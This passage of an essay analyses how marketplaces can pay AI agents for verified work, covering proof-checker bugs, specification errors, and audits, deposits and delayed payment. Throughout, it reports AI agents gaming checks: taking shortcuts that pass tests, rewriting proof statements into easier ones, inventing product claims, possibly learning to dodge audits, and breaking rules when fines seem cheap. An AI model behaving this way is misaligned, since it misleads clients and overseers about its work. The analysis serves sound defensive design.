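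Sometimes the specification itself is wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports such an error in libcrux, a formally verified encryption library. One formula in the specification should round to the nearest whole number but adds the wrong constant before dividing, so one typical input gives 312 instead of 208. A program could match that specification exactly and still compute the wrong function.

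An agent can also make a proof easier by changing what it has to prove. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into a simpler one and prove that instead. The client should therefore write the statement itself and have the checker confirm that the agent hasn't altered it. Even then, the statement may be too loose. In January 2026, members of the Lean Zulip forum discussed a formal mathematical claim that someone could satisfy by choosing an empty domain, which left nothing to prove (Lean Zulip, 2026). One member suggested a $1 million bet with Lean as the arbiter, which a meaningless proof could have won if the bet had used that wording.

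The proof checker can have bugs too, and AI is good at finding them. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, because of a bug in its kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. The developers released a fix an hour after getting the bug report, according to the official account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, the security company Trail of Bits used a different bug to get Lean to accept a short, false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). One part of Lean treated a piece of text as empty while another treated it as not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction like that.

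These bugs are a much smaller worry than a bad specification, because clients can guard against them. The false proof of Fermat's theorem relied on an extra assumption that Lean lists on request, so a client could reject any proof with assumptions it hasn't approved. For proofs that may be dishonest, the release notes from Lean (2026) recommend a separate tool called comparator. Several independent teams have also written their own kernels in different programming languages, and a false proof that has to pass three of them needs a bug in each.

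Checking a proof usually takes little work, but writing the specification and the proof takes much more. A correct repair without a proof would go unpaid, which both the client and the agent would consider a false reject. Writing proofs is getting easier as agents improve, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) already uses 500 tasks, based on real software bugs, in which the agent is told what the program is for only through a formal specification. Deciding what to specify is still hard to delegate to agents. *Specula* (2026) reports that even the strongest models can't reliably choose the right level of detail without an expert, and that they often assume a system follows the textbook when its designers deliberately did something else.

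*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests agent-written specifications by turning them into programs and running them on hidden examples. A client could test the checkout specification the same way, using a few baskets whose totals it knows. This would catch a specification that allows the shop to ignore discount codes, if one of the baskets has a discount code.

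## Audits, deposits and delayed payment

Even a hardened check will probably accept some shortcuts. The bug-fix example assumed that nobody rechecks the work after payment. Under that assumption, honest work earned an average of $10 a job, while the shortcut, which passed 60% of the time, earned $11.50. Later penalties can remove that $1.50 advantage if they cost the operator an average of at least $2.50 for each accepted shortcut ($1.50 divided by 0.6).

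### Checking some of the work

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. If they are indifferent to risk, only the chance of punishment multiplied by its size matters to them. A 10% chance of losing $25 deters them as much as a 1% chance of losing $250, since both cost $2.50 on average. Because catching people is expensive and raising a fine is not, the cheapest policy would be to check very rarely and punish very heavily.

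Becker also gives reasons for doubt. Juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is harsh, and people with experience in the courts generally believed that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, showed why checking every time can be wasteful. Suppose a borrower owes less after a bad year, and the lender must pay for an audit to find out what kind of year it was. Auditing every claim of a bad year would keep the borrower honest, but if a borrower caught lying loses everything, the lender can skip some audits at random and the borrower will still have no incentive to lie. Townsend assumes that audits never err. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that under very general conditions the best policy is to audit some reports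 at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose a marketplace audits 10% of accepted bug fixes by having an engineer examine them properly. The engineer catches 80% of the shortcuts, and a worker caught this way loses the $20 fee and a deposit of L dollars. An accepted shortcut then has an 8% chance of costing its operator $20 + L, so the shortcut earns an average of

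0.6 × [20 − 0.08 × (20 + L)] − 0.5.

This is $10.54 with no deposit and falls to $10, the amount honest work earns, when the deposit L is $11.25. With any larger deposit, honest work pays more.

But if engineers wrongly condemn 5% of the honest work they audit, an honest worker earns an average of 0.9 × [20 − 0.005 × (20 + L)] − 8 dollars per job, and the deposit, L, has to be about $14.50. Honest workers then earn about 16 cents less per job than they would without audits, because they lose the fee and the deposit on one accepted fix in 200.

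The deposit grows quickly as audits get worse at catching shortcuts.

| Accepted shortcuts that an audit catches | Deposit if audits never condemn honest work | Deposit if they condemn 5% of it | Honest profit per job in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $11.25 | $14.48 | $9.84 |
| 50% | $30 | $38.82 | $9.74 |
| 20% | $105 | $180 | $9.10 |
| 10% | $230 | $980 | $5.50 |
| 5% | $480 | No deposit is enough | |

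In the last row, a larger deposit favors the shortcut over honest work. Honest work passes the tests more often, so more of it is audited, and honest workers lose more on average from being wrongly failed than cheats lose from being caught.

An audit's overall detection rate can be misleading, because only the shortcuts that got past the first check matter. Suppose a second test suite catches half of all shortcuts, including the 40% that the first suite already rejects. Of the 60 in every 100 that remain, it catches ten. Even with no wrongful penalties, the deposit then has to be $130, not the $30 calculated from the overall 50% rate. If the audit reruns the first suite, it catches none of the remaining shortcuts and no deposit helps. An audit of one AI judge by another could catch almost as few, given how many mistakes Kohli's nine judges had in common.

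A marketplace could audit more often instead of requiring deposits. If a caught worker loses only the fee, auditing about 16% of accepted fixes is enough to remove the shortcut's advantage. At $30 per audit, that costs $4.69 per accepted fix, nearly as much as the $5 price rise that would have had the same effect. Rewarding honesty, as Mookherjee and Png suggest, is cheaper. With a 10% audit rate, and if honest work always passes the audit, a bonus of about $7 for each fix that passes would replace the $11.25 deposit and cost the client about 62 cents per honest job.

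Very small jobs are much harder to protect. If a job pays $1 and everything except the audit cost shrinks in proportion, the deposit is only 56 cents, but an audit still costs $30. Auditing one accepted job in ten would cost $3 per job, three times the price of the work. Auditing one in a thousand would reduce that to three cents per job but require a deposit of about $155.

A client could let a single audit decide the payment for many jobs. For example, it could hold the fees for a batch of 100 one-dollar jobs until the operator finishes them all. In 16% of batches, it would audit one accepted job and pay nothing for the batch if it found a shortcut. This removes the advantage of taking shortcuts without requiring a deposit, and costs about five cents per accepted job. It also works against an operator that cheats on only a few jobs, because cheating less reduces the risk of discovery and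 the extra profit in the same proportion. But a mistaken audit would cost an honest operator about $90, so the client should at least get a second opinion before refusing to pay.

### Paying later

A client can take back a fee only if the payment isn't final, and payments are final under both ERC-8183 and Stone's proposal. Stone's proposal requires no deposit from the provider and has no way to return money once it has left escrow.

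The client could instead hold the payment until it has used the work. A shop might run its repaired checkout for 30 days and pay if no customer reports the same problem. Shoppers who type "save20" and pay full price are likely to complain. The shortcut loses its advantage if use reveals at least one in eight of the shortcuts that pass the tests. The audits in the first example reveal only 8%, so ordinary use could easily reveal more than an engineer would and cost the client less. If use reveals 70% of accepted shortcuts, the client can pay most of the price immediately and hold back just $3.60.

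This is probably the best of these arrangements for a bug like this one, where failures show up quickly and the client can recognise them. It is much less useful for a security flaw that nobody exploits for three years, or for a blog post with an invented source that no reader checks. The client may also wrongly blame the agent if another change to the shop's software breaks the checkout again. If the client wrongly refuses to pay for 5% of accepted honest fixes, honest profit falls to $9.10, and the share of accepted shortcuts that must be exposed through use rises from 12.5% to 20%.

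The operator also has to wait for its money. If it finishes ten fixes a day and spends $8 on each, it will have spent $2,400 by the time the first payment arrives. A large company will hardly notice this, but it could keep a one-person operator out of the market as effectively as a deposit would.

A client can also make the price depend on later results. It could pay, say, five cents each time a shopper redeems a lower-case code over the next year. A useless patch would earn almost nothing. Pay tied to quality helped clients in Chiu and colleagues' simulated market, but real results measure quality less reliably than a simulator does. An honest operator would lose money if the shop had a bad year, and a dishonest one could collect payments by placing orders with lower-case codes and then cancelling them. Operators would also want a higher average price for taking on the risk, though one with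 hundreds of clients could spread it.

### Charging for submissions

A flat submission fee can deter submissions with almost no chance of success. In the earlier bug bounty example, a report would need about a one in 50 chance of success to be worth sending with a $10 fee, compared with one in 5,000 without it. A careful researcher whose reports are right 15% of the time would still gain from sending them. The fee does not make honest bug fixes more attractive than shortcuts, because the fee is the same for both.

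A fee that the marketplace refunds when the check accepts the work favours honesty, because honest work passes more often. In the bug-fix example, a refundable fee of $5 would bring both options down to $9.50. But the fee adds no information about quality. If an agent knows the tests and its shortcut always passes, it always gets the fee back, while the honest agent loses it on one job in ten.

### How AI models respond to penalties

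These calculations describe an operator that compares profits. A penalty affects the model itself only if the operator gives it new instructions, replaces it or trains it, or if the model considers the penalty when deciding what to do.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested audits and fines in training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to earn high scores from an automatic scorer with known weaknesses, and used two stronger scorers to estimate the true quality of its answers. For a random share of answers, they replaced the weak scorer's mark with this estimate and deducted a fine if the weak scorer had overrated the answer by more than a set amount. They then varied the audit rate and adjusted the fine so that the product of the two stayed the same, in which case Becker's reasoning would predict equal deterrence. Two other AI models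 compared the trained model's answers with those from before this training.

| Answers audited | Fine per point of excess overrating | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, heavy fines barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update to the model's weights. Becker's trade-off may therefore hold for an operator that can calculate averages but not for a model that learns from one penalty at a time. If an operator trains its model on its own payment record, the model would presumably need frequent audits to learn much from them. However, the models in the study were very small, and the penalties were score deductions, not money.

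The researchers also tried auditing only the answers that the weak scorer rated much higher than a second scorer did. Per audit, this worked about as well as choosing at random. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the level that triggered an audit. This may be an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

Telling a model about a fine can make it less likely to obey a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The law required a certified supplier for purchases over $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When they added that an audit was unlikely and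 the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it obeyed 100% of the time.

Five of the 12 models ignored the small fine when the rule was a clear requirement. With softer wording, mentioning the small fine lowered compliance in half of them. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study in which parents collected their children late from day-care centres more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, and the models are no longer new. Still, a marketplace should probably tell agents that shortcuts are forbidden and leave the size of the deposit to its contract with the operator.

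Models may respond more to consequences that affect their assigned goal. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants invented product features when lying had no consequences, but did so much less once it reduced their sales. By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested whether letting players punish one another would increase their contributions to a common fund. Punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but slightly lowered those of AI players of every size.

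*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which most punished agents offended again, typically within one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict. The results may differ because the merchants lost sales they were trying to make, whereas Anchor got the conflict it was told to create, but the experiments differ in many other ways too.

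### Holding the operator responsible

*Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that contracts, liability and regulation should apply to whoever runs the agents. An operator that has to pay for its agent's shortcuts can change the agent's instructions, which Anchor could not do.

For a single $20 job, though, a lawsuit would cost far more than the fee, and the client may not know who the operator is. A deposit avoids both problems because the operator hands over the money in advance. But a deposit large enough to deter shortcuts can be too small to compensate the client. If the broken checkout costs the shop $2,000 in sales, a $14.50 deposit covers less than 1% of the loss. Liability could cover the rest if the client can find the operator and the operator has the money.

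Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose contracts that combine several of these measures. Like Shi and Joo's system, the contracts rely on deposits and a set period for disputes, but here the client brings any dispute and has to match the agent's deposit. If software can't settle the matter, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

The matching deposit, like other challenge deposits, discourages false complaints but also some valid ones. If both sides put up $15 and the client gets its $20 back when it wins, a dispute is worth filing only if the client's chance of winning is above 43%. Who receives the confiscated money also matters, because a client that ran the audits itself and kept the proceeds would gain $34.50 whenever it rejected a good fix.

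Tomašev and colleagues want the contract to protect the agent as well, with compensation if the client cancels and a right to renegotiate if circumstances change. An agent that fails to deliver might have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. This is fair to the client but may not deter shortcuts. If a replacement costs $26, an operator caught taking a shortcut loses the $20 fee and another $6. With the audits described earlier, the average loss is $2.08 per accepted shortcut, less than the $2.50 needed to deter them.

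Responsibility gets harder to trace when agents hire other agents. If a client hires agent A and A passes the bug fix to agent B, the client has no contract with B. Tomašev and colleagues would hold A responsible to the client and let A recover its loss from B. For long chains, they suggest points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the human client for new authority.

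These proposals include no experiments, and they leave some gaps. If an error is found after the dispute period, the agent loses only reputation, which matters little to an operator that has already abandoned the account. A longer dispute period would help, but it would tie up honest operators' deposits for longer. An operator with 200 jobs under way and a $14.50 deposit on each already has $2,900 tied up, and a newcomer with good software may not have that much money.

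Clients with little money face a similar problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety could become a "luxury good" if thorough checking is expensive. They recommend a minimum standard for everyone, with compulsory checks for work such as financial transactions and health data. They also accept that simple, low-stakes tasks may have to skip such procedures because the overhead would exceed the value of the work. This probably applies to many of the one-dollar jobs that agents now do for each other.
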